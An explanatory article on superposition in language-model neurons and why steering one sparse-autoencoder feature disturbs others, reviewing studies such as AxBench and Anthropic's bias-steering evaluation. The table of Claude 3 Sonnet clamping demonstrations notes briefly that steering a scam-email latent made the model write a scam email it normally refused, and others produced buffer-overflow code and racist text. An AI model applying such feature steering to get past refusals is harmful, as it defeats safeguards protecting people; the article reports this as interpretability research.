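Language models can store more facts than they have neurons, which seems to require facts to share neurons. *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements in which the number of parameters needed to store F facts grew roughly as F log F, close to the theoretical optimum. The paper also gives a formula that sets an MLP's weights without training and stores facts at this rate. In a Hebbian memory, each stored association adds a small amount to the same shared weights.

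By a rough calculation, giving every fact its own neuron would be wasteful. A gated neuron in Qwen3-8B has about 12,000 weights, counting its two input vectors and its output vector. Specifying one answer out of a million takes about 20 bits, so if each weight stored only one bit, a single neuron's weights could hold about 600 such answers.

A neuron can take part in many facts and still have one meaning, like the neuron for a single colour in the code for coloured shapes. Similarly, Shone and Dunlap found that they usually had to change many neurons to make a language model get a fact wrong, but that most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact. Efficient storage of facts is therefore good evidence that facts share neurons, but much weaker evidence that unrelated features do.

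An older experiment suggests that models do benefit from superposition in neurons. The blog post *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* describes a nonlinearity that penalised superposition and made the model perform worse. An additional normalisation step largely restored performance and kept the gains in interpretability. The Anthropic researchers suspected that this step helped partly by allowing superposition again through small activations. If they were right, a neuron could seem to represent a single feature at its strongest activations while its weaker ones carried other information that the model uses. However, changing the nonlinearity may also have hurt performance for reasons unrelated to superposition.

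In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. A neuron that reads from a residual stream where features overlap picks up a little noise. If the neuron's own activation is also shared between features, this adds a second source of error, which would be passed on to later layers. The network could correct such errors by rounding readings back towards 0 and 1, as in the theoretical constructions, but Linsefors thinks this is probably not worthwhile.

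Linsefors also points to VPD, a method that splits a model's trained weights into components. It found fewer active components in the MLP blocks than there are neurons. This is evidence against heavy superposition only if the method finds nearly all the components. Sparse autoencoders miss many rare concepts, and a decomposition of the weights might miss them too.

### Clean neurons and a crowded stream

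The 2026 results contradict the view that most MLP neurons in current language models are arbitrary mixtures, and Cammarata's reanalysis removes a famous example for it. These findings don't contradict the toy models, which show only that superposition can reduce loss under certain conditions. They also don't directly overturn what Gurnee and colleagues found in the early layers of older models, whose neurons had no gates.

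They also don't rule out superposition in the residual stream. Linsefors expects this kind of compression there, so both views can be right. In an interview on Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, described MLPs as already fairly sparse and tractable but said he expected the residual stream to need a separate tool.

The architecture gives no coordinate of the residual stream a special role, but Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* reports that some coordinates stand out in practice. It tentatively attributes this to Adam, a common training algorithm that rescales the updates to each coordinate separately. The pattern seems to be a side effect of training, and it doesn't give the stream any more dimensions.

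The residual stream is much narrower than the set of neurons that write to it. The *Neuron Persona Library*, a catalogue of experiments on single neurons, lists 36 layers of 12,288 neurons for Qwen3-8B, or 108 neurons for each of the stream's 4,096 dimensions. This ratio alone doesn't prove superposition, because many neurons may write the same thing.

There is some evidence that neurons in different layers repeat one another. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output vector keeps roughly the same meaning when they move it to most other layers, so neurons in different layers can write the same concept. Results for the largest Gemma 3 model also suggest repetition. The model needs about 286,000 active neurons per token, or about 4,600 per layer on average, but its residual stream has only 5,376 dimensions. The active neurons therefore outnumber the dimensions after two layers, and no linear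 or sparse decoder could recover 286,000 independent values from 5,376 numbers. Many of the neurons must reinforce one another or combine into a smaller set of features, so the number of neurons is a poor estimate of the number of features.

Neurons that each respond to a single feature can suggest superposition in the residual stream. Each MLP layer of Qwen3-8B has three times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and they all receive the same vector as input. If most of them detect different features, and the model uses what they detect, the stream seems to contain more distinct features than it has dimensions.

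However, neurons can also compute new features from a smaller stored set. A set of 158 features contains 12,403 pairs, enough to give every neuron in a layer its own pair to detect. Gated neurons are well suited to this because they multiply two readings. Real neurons surely don't all detect pairs, but the example shows that the stream need not hold a separate feature for each neuron, even if every neuron is perfectly clean.

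Sparse autoencoders provide another count. The largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had about 12 million live latents for one layer, presumably far more than the layer has dimensions. Some of these latents are fragments of the same feature, and others may represent combinations of features, so this count isn't reliable either. But without superposition, all the latents would have to come from no more features than the layer has dimensions. Given how many people, places and technical subjects the model can distinguish, I would be surprised if that were true.

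A more direct test would take more than 4,096 candidate features in one layer of Qwen3-8B, check that each can be read while others are active, and alter each one separately to see whether the output changes. Without such a test, superposition in the residual stream is likely but unproven, and its extent is unknown. This matters because most single-feature steering adds a vector to the residual stream, where features can interfere even if the MLP neurons are clean.

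## Why does turning up one feature change others?

Steering adds a multiple of one feature's direction to the activation vector. Later layers then pick up part of this addition when they read any feature whose direction overlaps with the steered one. The size of this effect is easy to calculate when the directions are known, but it is harder to show that it causes the off-target effects of steering in real models, because at least four other mechanisms can produce them.

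### Overlap, strength and thresholds

Let v be the direction of the steered feature, a the steering strength, and rⱼ the direction along which a later layer reads feature j. Steering replaces h with h + av, so the reading of feature j becomes

rⱼ · (h + av) = rⱼ · h + a(rⱼ · v)

The last term, the spill, is the strength times the overlap between v and feature j's reading direction. It doesn't depend on h, so every steered token gets the same shift, whatever the text.

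Small shifts may have no effect, because a negative bias followed by a ReLU acts as a threshold. Suppose the overlap is 0.02 and the threshold is 0.5. At strength 10 the shift is 0.2, which the threshold removes. At strength 50 the shift is 1.0, which exceeds the threshold. An absent feature still reads as zero up to a strength of 0.5/0.02 = 25.

This protection weakens when other active features have already raised the reading. If they have raised it to 0.4, a strength of 5 is enough to cross the threshold. A feature that is already active has no protection, because its reading is above the threshold and any shift changes it.

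Features also have different overlaps with v, so they cross their thresholds at different strengths. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B's residual stream, the overlaps of random directions would be spread around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.021. With 100,000 absent features, all with a threshold of 0.5 and a reading of zero before steering, this gives:

| Strength | Shift at an overlap of 0.02 | Absent features that cross the threshold |
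|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1 | probably none |
| 10 | 0.2 | about 800 |
| 20 | 0.4 | about 11,500 |
| 50 | 1.0 | about 32,000 |

Feature directions in real models aren't random and their thresholds vary, so only the general pattern applies to them. A latent can seem to have few side effects in a weak test but disturb hundreds of features at twice the strength.

When features form clusters, the effect on other features also depends heavily on the steering direction. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) defines collateral damage as the average squared change along the directions of all other features. For plain addition with strength a, this equals a² times the average squared overlap between the steering direction and the other features, so doubling the strength quadruples the damage. Ten features with an overlap of 0.6 add 3.6a² to the sum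 before averaging, while ten with an overlap of 0.02 add only 0.004a².

Nobody has a full list of a model's features, so Nguyen and colleagues used the directions in which ordinary activations vary to estimate the damage. Versions of Qwen2.5-14B with more damage by this measure scored lower on six benchmarks, with correlations stronger than −0.9. These correlations don't isolate the effect of overlap, because a larger intervention both raises the measure and moves activations further from their normal values.

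### Interference weights

Some of the change in other features is part of the model's normal computation. If a model has learned that bridges are often in cities, turning up a bridge feature should raise some city features. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) examines how to separate these connections from accidental ones.

You can measure the connection between a feature in one layer and a feature in the next by multiplying the weights along the path between them. If the features overlap with others, the result adds the real connection to an accidental one, called an interference weight. One pair of features might have a real connection of 0.4 and no interference, while another has no real connection and an interference weight of 0.4. Both pairs measure 0.4, and turning up the first feature has the same effect on the second in each pair.

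They demonstrated this with the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, treating it as a circuit that should copy each of 100 features through 20 dimensions. The ideal connections are 1 from each feature to itself and 0 to every other, so any connection between different features is interference. To identify interference without knowing the ideal connections, they removed one connection at a time and measured the loss. Removing a real connection raises the loss, while removing an interfering one lowers it or doesn't change it. Real connections also reappeared in a second network trained from a different random start, but the interfering connections in the two networks were unrelated.

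Discarding small connections would take much less computation, but it can fail to separate real connections from interference. For the base64 latent in the one-layer model of Bricken and colleagues, some connections that made sense were no larger than some that didn't. Olah and colleagues reproduced this problem in a toy network that had to compute a random set of connections, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, where real and interference weights overlapped strongly in size. Testing every connection by its effect on the loss is impractical for a large dictionary, since 10 million latents in each of two layers have 100 trillion possible connections. The results from Olah and colleagues are preliminary, and they have low confidence in all of them.

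Under the loss-based definition, some overlaps count as real connections rather than interference. The overlap between "December" and "Christmas" in the networks of Prieto and colleagues would count as one, because removing it would raise the loss.

Steering may also expose overlaps that rarely matter in normal text. In another toy model, Olah and colleagues used two sets of 100 features that were never active together. Connections between the sets varied more than those within a set, and some were large and negative. Training can tolerate such overlaps because the features are never active together, but steering can activate them at the same time. In the earlier example of two features in one dimension, h = x₁ − x₂. If the second feature has value 1 and you steer the first with strength 3, h becomes 2. The first feature then reads as 2 and the second as 0.

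### Does less overlap make interventions cleaner?

The most direct way to test whether overlap is the cause is to reduce it and repeat the intervention. In *Superposition Without Interference?*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) retrained a TopK autoencoder with 65,536 latents for Gemma 2 2B, penalizing the squared overlaps between decoder directions. They used three penalty strengths, plus a version without the penalty. They then placed the autoencoder after layer 13 of 26, so that all information had to pass through it, and fine-tuned the language model on mathematics problems while keeping the decoder directions fixed.

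Their theoretical argument uses a linear readout without thresholds. It bounds the squared difference between the intended and actual outputs, averaged over latents, by a constant times

(interference without steering) + a²(F − 1)μ

where μ is the average squared overlap between two of the F latents. The penalty can reduce the second term but not remove it. With 65,536 directions in 2,304 dimensions, (F − 1)μ can't fall below about 27.

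Miller and colleagues found 12 latents for men's names and chose 30 word problems about men. They switched off the latent for the name in each problem and inserted another name's latent, which gave 12 × 11 × 30 = 3,960 swaps. The new name appeared in 62.2% of answers without the penalty and in 74.9% with the strongest penalty. Mathematical accuracy was about the same in all four models. In one example outside this set, they replaced the "Mike" latent with one for aquariums, and the model wrote about Aquaman and still reached the correct answer, 624.

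A higher share of correct names shows that the intended change worked more often. Two other measures are closer to off-target effects. One is the share of the original answer that survives in the same order after the swap. The other is the difference between the latents active in the two answers:

| Overlap penalty | Text preserved (higher is better) | Difference in latents (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
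| none | 0.763 | 0.222 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.746 | 0.254 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.730 | 0.235 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.773 | 0.214 |

The strongest penalty gave slightly better results than no penalty, but the two weaker ones gave worse results even though they also reduced overlap. Miller and colleagues consider the results for the weaker penalties inconclusive. They trained only one autoencoder per penalty, so differences of this size could come from variation between training runs. The 3,960 swaps also reuse the same 12 names and 30 problems, and changing a name shouldn't affect the arithmetic. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that less overlap makes the intended change more dependable, but weak evidence that it reduces side effects. The model had also adapted to new directions, so it may behave differently from one with its original features.

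A simpler approach leaves the model unchanged and makes the steering directions perpendicular to one another. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) tried this with directions for personality traits, some of which overlapped heavily (extraversion and openness had a cosine similarity of 0.68). Removing the overlaps made the traits less dependent on one another but greatly weakened the steering. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) found that perpendicular directions helped when steering several traits at once, but some interference remained.

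The spill formula predicts this because spill depends on how much the steering direction overlaps with other features' reading directions. Suppose two steering directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and later layers read the corresponding features along (1, −0.3) and (0.3, 1). Each steering direction has an overlap of 1 with its own feature's reading direction. Steering the first feature with strength 10 raises the second one's reading by 3, while steering the second with the same strength lowers the first one's reading by 3. The spill is substantial and has opposite signs in the two cases, even though the steering directions are perpendicular.

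### Predicting side effects before steering

If overlap is the main cause of side effects, steering latents in crowded parts of the dictionary should cause more of them. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) tested this on 300 latents in each of four models. Duan added each latent's direction with strength 1 at the last token of many short texts, then counted how many latents in a later layer's dictionary changed by more than 0.05.

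To first order, the change in a later latent j is

a(gⱼ · v)

where gⱼ is the gradient of its activation, the direction in which a small change to h raises it fastest. This has the same form as the spill formula, but gⱼ includes everything the layers in between compute and can differ from one text to another. It therefore covers real connections as well as accidental overlap.

Duan predicted the counts from statistics available before steering. Some describe the dictionary's geometry, such as decoder crowding, the average overlap between a latent's direction and its nearest neighbours. Others describe how often latents are active together and how strongly a direction affects the scores of possible next tokens. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and measured counts, where 1 would mean a perfect ranking:

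| Model | Geometry alone | All statistics except activation strength |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.09 | 0.61 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.54 | 0.63 |

Decoder crowding was the best single predictor in GPT-2 small, with a correlation of 0.47. In Pythia-70M and Llama 3.1 8B, the best predictor was the size of the direct effect on next-token scores. This may partly reflect scale, because a latent with a larger overall effect will push more later latents past a fixed limit of 0.05.

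Duan reduced this problem in a second test by counting disturbed latents per unit of effect on the next-token scores. The test compared latents predicted to steer cleanly with latents predicted not to, using texts that hadn't informed the predictions. The latents predicted to steer cleanly disturbed 26% fewer others in Llama 3.1 8B, 13% fewer in GPT-2 small and 4% fewer in Gemma 2 2B. Pythia-70M showed no significant difference, although its predicted-clean latents had more consistent effects across texts. In GPT-2 small, the advantage shrank when Duan doubled the steering strength.

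The general method of predicting side effects from easily computed statistics transfers between models better than any particular predictor does. Crowding may matter in GPT-2 small because features overlap there, but a dictionary that splits one feature into many similar latents would also be crowded. Geometry did not work as a predictor in Pythia-70M, which suggests that overlap is not the dominant cause in every model.

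A larger experiment is harder to explain by overlap alone. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three open models with up to 52 directions and measured the effect on 67 behaviours, such as thoroughness and refusal. They found each direction by comparing activations on prompts that encourage a behaviour with those on prompts that suppress it, so the directions are not single latents. Another model scored the answers from 1 to 4. In 33% to 50% of the pairs of different behaviours, steering one significantly changed the other, typically by 0.20 to 0.25 points.

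The similarity of two steering directions explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. When two behaviours affected each other, the effects had opposite signs in 18–26% of cases. In Gemma 3 4B, for example, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Cosine similarity is symmetric, so it can't predict this difference. A direction's similarity to the refusal direction also didn't indicate how much steering along it would change refusal.

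These results rule out a simple account in which similarity between steering directions determines the side effects. Interference remains a possible explanation, because separate reading directions can produce opposite signs, as in the example above. Ong and colleagues predicted side effects better with a method that includes reading directions. They estimated how a change at the steered layer would look a few layers later and applied a linear probe for each behaviour. Among the 10% of side effects predicted to be largest, the method got the sign right in 68–78% of cases, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common sign.

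Random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007 points. If most side effects came from small accidental overlaps, a random direction should have caused many of them too. Behaviour scores may miss small changes in narrow features, however, and a random direction may lie mostly outside the part of the stream that later layers use. Still, the result suggests that the larger side effects come from something more specific than random overlap.

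### Activations outside their normal range

Strong steering can change other features even when their directions don't overlap with the steering direction. Most transformers rescale the residual stream to roughly a fixed length before each layer uses it. If the activation vector has length 100 and you add a perpendicular vector of length 200, the sum has length of about 224. Rescaling then reduces the reading of every non-overlapping feature to about 45% of its normal value.

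Later layers may also respond unpredictably to activations unlike any they received in training. *Why Steering Works* (2026) models steering on the assumption that output quality falls as activations move away from their usual region. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) compared the lengths of successful steering vectors with those of the changes that occur naturally when a model switches tasks. The steering vectors were 77 times as long as the median natural change in a Qwen model and 26 times as long in a Llama model. Vectors of natural size had little effect.

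The best evidence of harm comes from image generators. *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (Cassano, Renzulli et al., 2026) tested four methods that remove an object from generated images by giving the object's latents negative values. At typical strengths, 45–100% of the changed activations had lengths outside the normal range, and 43–61% of the images had visible defects, compared with 1–2% without steering. Weaker steering often left the object in place.

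They then used the same latents only to locate the object in the image, and replaced the activations there with activations from elsewhere. Defects fell from 57% to 16% with one method and from 61% to 8% with another. With two of the methods, the model also became better at generating concepts that should have been unaffected. Since the latents were the same, their ability to locate the object wasn't the problem. But the replacement discards everything in that part of the image, so it differs from steering in more than the size of the activations. It also didn't help with every object, since images with dogs removed had almost as many defects as before.

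You could separate this cause from overlap by comparing interventions that move the target feature equally far but leave the activations at different distances from their normal range. Side effects from overlap should remain when the activations stay in that range, while those caused by leaving it should disappear. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) made this kind of comparison for questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. If the days lie on a circle of radius 1, a straight line from Monday to Thursday passes within 0.22 of the centre, where there are no days. Steering along a curve fitted to real activations gave more natural outputs than steering in a straight line.

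Pushing activations outside their normal range should do damage in almost any direction, including a random one. Ong and colleagues used only strengths at which the text stayed coherent, and steering in random directions had almost no effect. Abnormal activations therefore explain incoherent text and damaged images better than they explain the side effects in that experiment.

### Directions that mix concepts

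A steering direction may itself contain several features, as the "short" latent in Gemma 2 2B does because of absorption. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) points out that a direction derived from two contrasting sets of examples may pick up anything else that differs between them. In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, very few of the training examples for warmth and sycophancy were warm but not sycophantic, so a warmth direction derived from them would probably include some sycophancy.

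You can test for this by estimating the feature again with, for example, a different dictionary or a more balanced set of examples. If the side effect disappears while the intended effect remains, the first direction was a mixture. If the side effect persists with every good estimate, the cause is more likely to be in the model. You can also vary the steering strength. A mixed direction should affect the extra concept even at low strength, whereas a side effect from a small overlap may appear only above a threshold.

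### Features that belong together

Some side effects are correct consequences of the change. A model steered to place a city in France should also describe the city's inhabitants as speaking French, even if the user only wanted to change the city's location. A better steering direction would not remove this effect without also removing something the model has learned.

Ong and colleagues found a pattern that may reflect such links. In all three models, a single trade-off between elaborate and terse answers accounted for about 64% of the variance in side effects. For example, steering towards initiative also tended to make explanations longer. Independent accidental overlaps would be unlikely to produce one dominant pattern. But the same pattern explained only about 9–10% of the variance in answers without steering, so the behaviours are less closely linked in normal use. The prompts that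 define many of these directions may also have encouraged longer answers, in which case the directions would mix the intended behaviour with length.

Shi and colleagues describe a study that steered sparse autoencoder latents in a model of clinical recordings, using random changes to the latents as a control. Age and disease were so closely coupled that steering could not change either without changing the other. It can be hard to tell whether the model has learned that the two go together in patients or the autoencoder has failed to separate them.

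If two features are really linked, the second should also become more active when the first occurs naturally, without steering. Blocking the connection between them should make the model's predictions worse. If the features only overlap by accident, blocking the connection should improve predictions or leave them unchanged, and the overlap should differ between models trained from different random starts.

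### Later layers that compensate

Later layers can partly undo a steering intervention, which makes it harder to see how overlap relates to side effects. *Stories in Space* (2026) steered a model at one layer with a direction for happiness, and the effect disappeared within a few layers. Steering a range of layers carried the effect through to the output. *MoRFI* (2026) found that the most effective interventions on certain latents went well past the values they were meant to restore, which might mean that later layers correct imprecise changes.

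Large models can also recover partway through an answer. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked models for explanations while turning up an unrelated latent. In one case, they asked Llama 3.3 70B how to calculate a probability while turning up a latent for body positions. It began with standing, sitting and lying, wrote that it had made a mistake, and started again on probability. Llama 3.3 70B recovered this way in 3.8% of its answers, and four smaller models did so in fewer than 1% of theirs. Without steering, none of 7,892 answers contained a restart.

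Zeroing 26 latents associated with staying on topic lowered the restart rate to 2.8%, while zeroing random latents did not. Part of the recovery is a reaction to the text already written, since an unsteered model also restarted in 7–13.5% of cases when McKenzie and colleagues gave it an off-topic opening. They counted only explicit restarts, so the results are little guide to how often layers compensate without one.

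Compensation can increase side effects. If later layers cancel 80% of the change in the steered feature, you need five times the strength for the same result, which also makes any spill they don't cancel five times as large. You could detect compensation by comparing feature readings across layers. Spill from overlap should be present at the first layer that reads the steered vector, while compensation should develop over later layers and oppose the original change. You could also hold the outputs of later layers at their values from an unsteered run, which would keep the direct effect of the added vector but prevent those layers from responding to it.

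## How reliable is single-feature steering in practice?

Steering a latent may fail to produce the change that its description suggests, or it may produce that change along with unintended ones. The early demonstrations on Claude 3 Sonnet showed striking changes of the intended kind. Later measurements showed both failures, and researchers have since disagreed about how much of the problem comes from steering the wrong latents.

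### Clamping latents in Claude 3 Sonnet

In their steering experiments, Templeton and colleagues fixed a latent at a chosen value while the model processed text. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, spell out the steps:

1. Run the activation vector h through the autoencoder to get the latent values z and the reconstruction ĥ, and keep the error h − ĥ.
2. Replace the chosen latent's value zᵢ with a fixed value c.
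3. Decode the changed list, add the error back, and pass the result to the rest of the model.

Adding the error back preserves whatever the dictionary fails to reconstruct. The three steps amount to replacing h with

h + (c − zᵢ)dᵢ

so clamping adds the latent's direction with a strength that depends on how active the latent already is. Suppose its highest recorded value is 4 and c is 40. A token on which the latent is inactive gets a push of 40, and one on which it is at its highest value gets a push of 36. At such high settings, clamping is almost the same as adding a fixed multiple of the direction.

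The strengths varied a good deal between demonstrations:

| Latent | Clamped to this multiple of its highest value | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Bridge | 10 | the model described itself as the bridge |
| addition | 5 | it said that a function multiplying 1 by 2 returns 3 |
| unsafe code | 5 | it wrote a program with a buffer overflow |
| errors in code | 3 | it invented an error message for correct code |
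| errors in code | −5 | it gave the output that faulty code would have produced without the fault |
| scam emails | 10 | it wrote a scam email that it normally refused to write |
| AI assistant | −2 | it said it was a person |
| hatred and slurs | 20 | it alternated between racist text and condemning itself for it |

These demonstrations are good evidence that the latents can affect behaviour. Templeton and colleagues had interpreted the latents only from texts that activate them, then steered them in texts where they were inactive, and the results still fitted the interpretations. But they picked the examples and strengths by hand, so the demonstrations don't show how often steering a typical latent would work at a strength set in advance. Some results also depended on small details. With the code-error latent at −5, adding one more Python input marker to the prompt made the model rewrite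 the faulty code correctly instead of predicting its output.

Anthropic also released a public version of the bridge experiment, Golden Gate Claude, for about a day in May 2024. dlouapre tried to reproduce it with the Eiffel Tower in Llama 3.1 8B and found a clear latent for the tower in a middle layer, with a highest recorded value of 4.77. Steering at five to ten times this value would mean strengths of about 24 to 48, but strengths above 20 almost always produced gibberish.

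Even within the workable range, no single strength worked for both "Who are you?" and a request for business ideas. At a strength of 8, the model answered "Who are you?" as if it were a large metal structure, but its business ideas showed no obvious effect. At 11, the business ideas mentioned the Eiffel Tower, but the answer to "Who are you?" became repetitive nonsense.

The best strengths were about half the typical length of the activation vector in that layer. A multiple of a latent's highest value is a poor unit for comparing models because it doesn't show how large the push is relative to the activations. dlouapre also got better results from clamping than from adding a fixed amount. The two methods differ more at these lower strengths. With a setting of 8, for example, clamping adds only 3.23 on a token where the latent is already at 4.77. This may help avoid overshooting when the model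 is already writing about the tower.

### Side effects on other biases

In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues reported no evidence that latents had effects different from what their activations suggested. Five months later, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* described several latents in the same model that did. It tested 29 latents related to social bias and political ideology, from the dictionary of 34 million latents, at nine steering strengths between −20 and 20.

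The researchers tested whether steering damaged the model's general abilities, using MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, and PubMedQA, which asks questions about medical research. Steering at strengths between −5 and 5 had relatively little effect on accuracy for any of the 29 latents, but accuracy fell sharply outside that range. If the earlier demonstrations measured strength on the same scale, the bridge and scam-email examples were well outside this range.

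Within the safer range, steering a latent often had the intended effect. Raising a latent for opposition to abortion from −5 to 5 increased the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 percentage points. But raising a latent for awareness of gender bias increased gender bias by 10% on BBQ, a benchmark for social bias. The latent's label describes the topic of the text that activates it, so raising a latent for discussions of bias doesn't necessarily make the model less biased.

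The same latent increased age bias by 13%, more than it increased gender bias, although it doesn't necessarily activate on text about age. The abortion latent had an even larger side effect, raising the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 percentage points, while a latent about immigration raised it by only 3.9.

The cause of these side effects is unclear. People who oppose abortion may be more likely to favour restricting immigration, so the model may have learned to associate the two positions. In that case, the side effect would be a correct consequence of the steering rather than interference. Age bias is harder to explain this way, although both kinds of bias may depend on a general tendency to answer with stereotypes.

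Some broad effects were useful. Turning up a latent for multiple perspectives or one for neutrality tended to reduce bias in all nine of the benchmark's categories. Raising the multiple-perspectives latent from 0 to 5, for example, reduced age bias by 17% and disability bias by 7%.

The evaluation had several weaknesses. The researchers sampled only ten answers per question, which made the results noisy, and they steered the user's question as well as the model's answer. Multiple-choice tests are also a poor measure of the quality of longer text. In a small additional experiment, Anthropic found that prompts meant to change the model's political answers had side effects comparable to those of steering. Ordinary instructions may activate the same associations as steering does, so the side effects are not good evidence of a fault peculiar to latents.

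### AxBench

The social-bias evaluation covered 29 latents and did not systematically compare steering with other methods. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested 500 concepts at each of two layers in Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. The concepts came from automatic labels on Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of latents, so each had a latent that supposedly represented it.

A language model judged each steered answer on whether it included the concept, whether it addressed the user's instruction, and whether it was fluent. Each rating was 0, 1 or 2. The overall score was the harmonic mean,

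3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

or zero if any of the ratings was zero. Jørgensen and Hansen give examples from their own tests with the same scoring. With an alcohol latent turned up, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French and then warned against excessive drinking. The ratings were 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, for a score of 1.5. With a China latent turned up, the model answered a question about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, by describing Beijing. The concept was clearly present, but the answer got 0 for the instruction and therefore 0 overall.

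Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths for each concept. They used five instructions to choose the best strength and another five to measure the result. They also tested how well each method could detect the concept in text, using a measure on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The scores below are averages over both models and both layers:

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
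| Rank-one finetuning | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Latent chosen by detection on labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

A method would average about 0.165 if one answer in nine scored 1.5 and the rest scored 0. Steering with a single latent therefore usually fell far short of producing a fluent, relevant answer that included the concept, even at the best strength found for that latent.

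The difference-in-means method subtracts the average activation on examples without the concept from the average on examples with it. It did somewhat better than latents in Wu and colleagues' tests, but Templeton and colleagues found that directions of this kind usually failed where latents worked. The amount of data may explain the difference, since Wu and colleagues had 144 examples per concept, while Templeton and colleagues used only the few examples with which they had found each latent.

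The table also shows that detecting a concept and producing it are different tasks. Choosing latents by how well they detect the concept raised their detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but did not improve steering. The linear probe was among the best detectors but steered worse than the latents. A direction that detects a concept well avoids other features that might cause false alarms, but adding it to the activations may not resemble what the model does when the concept is present.

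Rank-one finetuning uses labelled examples to learn one direction per concept, training it for both detection and steering. At test time it adds this direction to the residual stream, just as latent steering does. Its much higher score shows that a single added vector can steer better than the latents did, even in a space crowded with features, so the latents' directions were worse choices for steering. Overlap between features could still be part of the reason, since training on the output may find a direction that avoids disturbing other features.

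AxBench measures whether steering works without ruining the answer, but it misses many side effects. An answer could mention the right concept, follow the instruction and read fluently even if steering had also changed the model's political opinions. The low scores are therefore strong evidence that steering fails to produce the intended change, but only indirect evidence about side effects.

### Choosing latents by what they do to the output

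Wu and colleagues attributed part of the poor result to the automatic labels, which often describe individual words rather than broader ideas. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argued that the main problem was the choice of latent. They separated two roles that a latent can have:

- An input feature mainly reflects the tokens that activate it.
- An output feature mainly makes particular tokens more likely to come next.

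To find a latent's characteristic tokens, they applied the model's output matrix directly to the latent's decoder direction and took the 20 highest-scoring tokens. The input score is the share of the latent's most activating tokens that are on this list. For the output score, they strongly steered the latent on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measured how much this raised the probability of the listed token ranked highest in the model's predictions. If steering raises the probability of "hair" from near zero to 0.8 and makes it the top prediction, the output score is about 0.8.

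In Gemma 2 2B and 9B, latents with high input scores were mostly in the first half of the layers, and latents with high output scores were mostly in the last third. Few latents scored high on both. One early latent responded to the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82 but an output score close to zero. Steering with it at high strength made the model repeat "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". A later latent for hair had a low input score and a high output score, and steering with it at a suitable strength made the model write a coherent sentence about a girl's hair.

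This gives a simple explanation for some steering failures. A latent that represents the word the model has just read may be correctly labelled, but turning it up makes the model continue from that word rather than write about it.

Removing latents with output scores below 0.01 eliminated about 60% of a random sample from all layers and made the remaining ones better on average at producing their characteristic tokens. Part of this improvement is built in, because the output score and the measure of success use the same list of tokens. AxBench provides a more independent test, since the judge looks for the labelled concept. The results for Gemma 2 9B were:

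| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Latents, reported by Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Latents without a filter, retested by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Latents with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA, reported by Wu and colleagues | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting, reported by Wu and colleagues | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues report that filtering latents improves steering scores two- to threefold, but they compare their filtered latents with the scores that Wu and colleagues reported. Their own unfiltered latents already scored much higher than that, possibly because they used different instructions and a different judge. Compared with these unfiltered latents, which are a fairer baseline, filtering improved the score by 86% in layer 20 and 21% in layer 31.

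The filter also drops any concept whose latent steers badly instead of finding a better latent for it. The scores for LoRA and prompting still include all the concepts. The filtered score is the relevant one for someone who is free to choose among latents, but someone who needs to steer a particular concept may find that no latent passes.

### Better labels

Jørgensen and Hansen improved the labels as well as the selection of latents. They used posts that users of 11 Stack Exchange forums had tagged with topics such as "baseball". For each latent in two layers of Gemma 2 9B, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which it was active, then found the tag that this share predicted best. They discarded rare tags and latents with low output scores, and kept the 50 best latent-tag pairs.

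On several forums, the latents scored about as well as the LoRA result from AxBench, but prompting was still better. Some of the gain came from the new labels, which were simpler than Neuronpedia's and also raised prompting's scores. But the method had also found better latents, since the selected ones steered better than random ones when both kept their original Neuronpedia labels. Leaving out the output score made only a modest difference.

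The last result is surprising, given how much the output score helped Arad and colleagues. Jørgensen and Hansen's method already favours latents that are active throughout a post on a topic, rather than on a particular word. These latents may be more likely to represent what the text is about, and so to influence what comes next. This would also explain why choosing latents by detection did not help in AxBench, which scored each latent by its highest activation on any one token.

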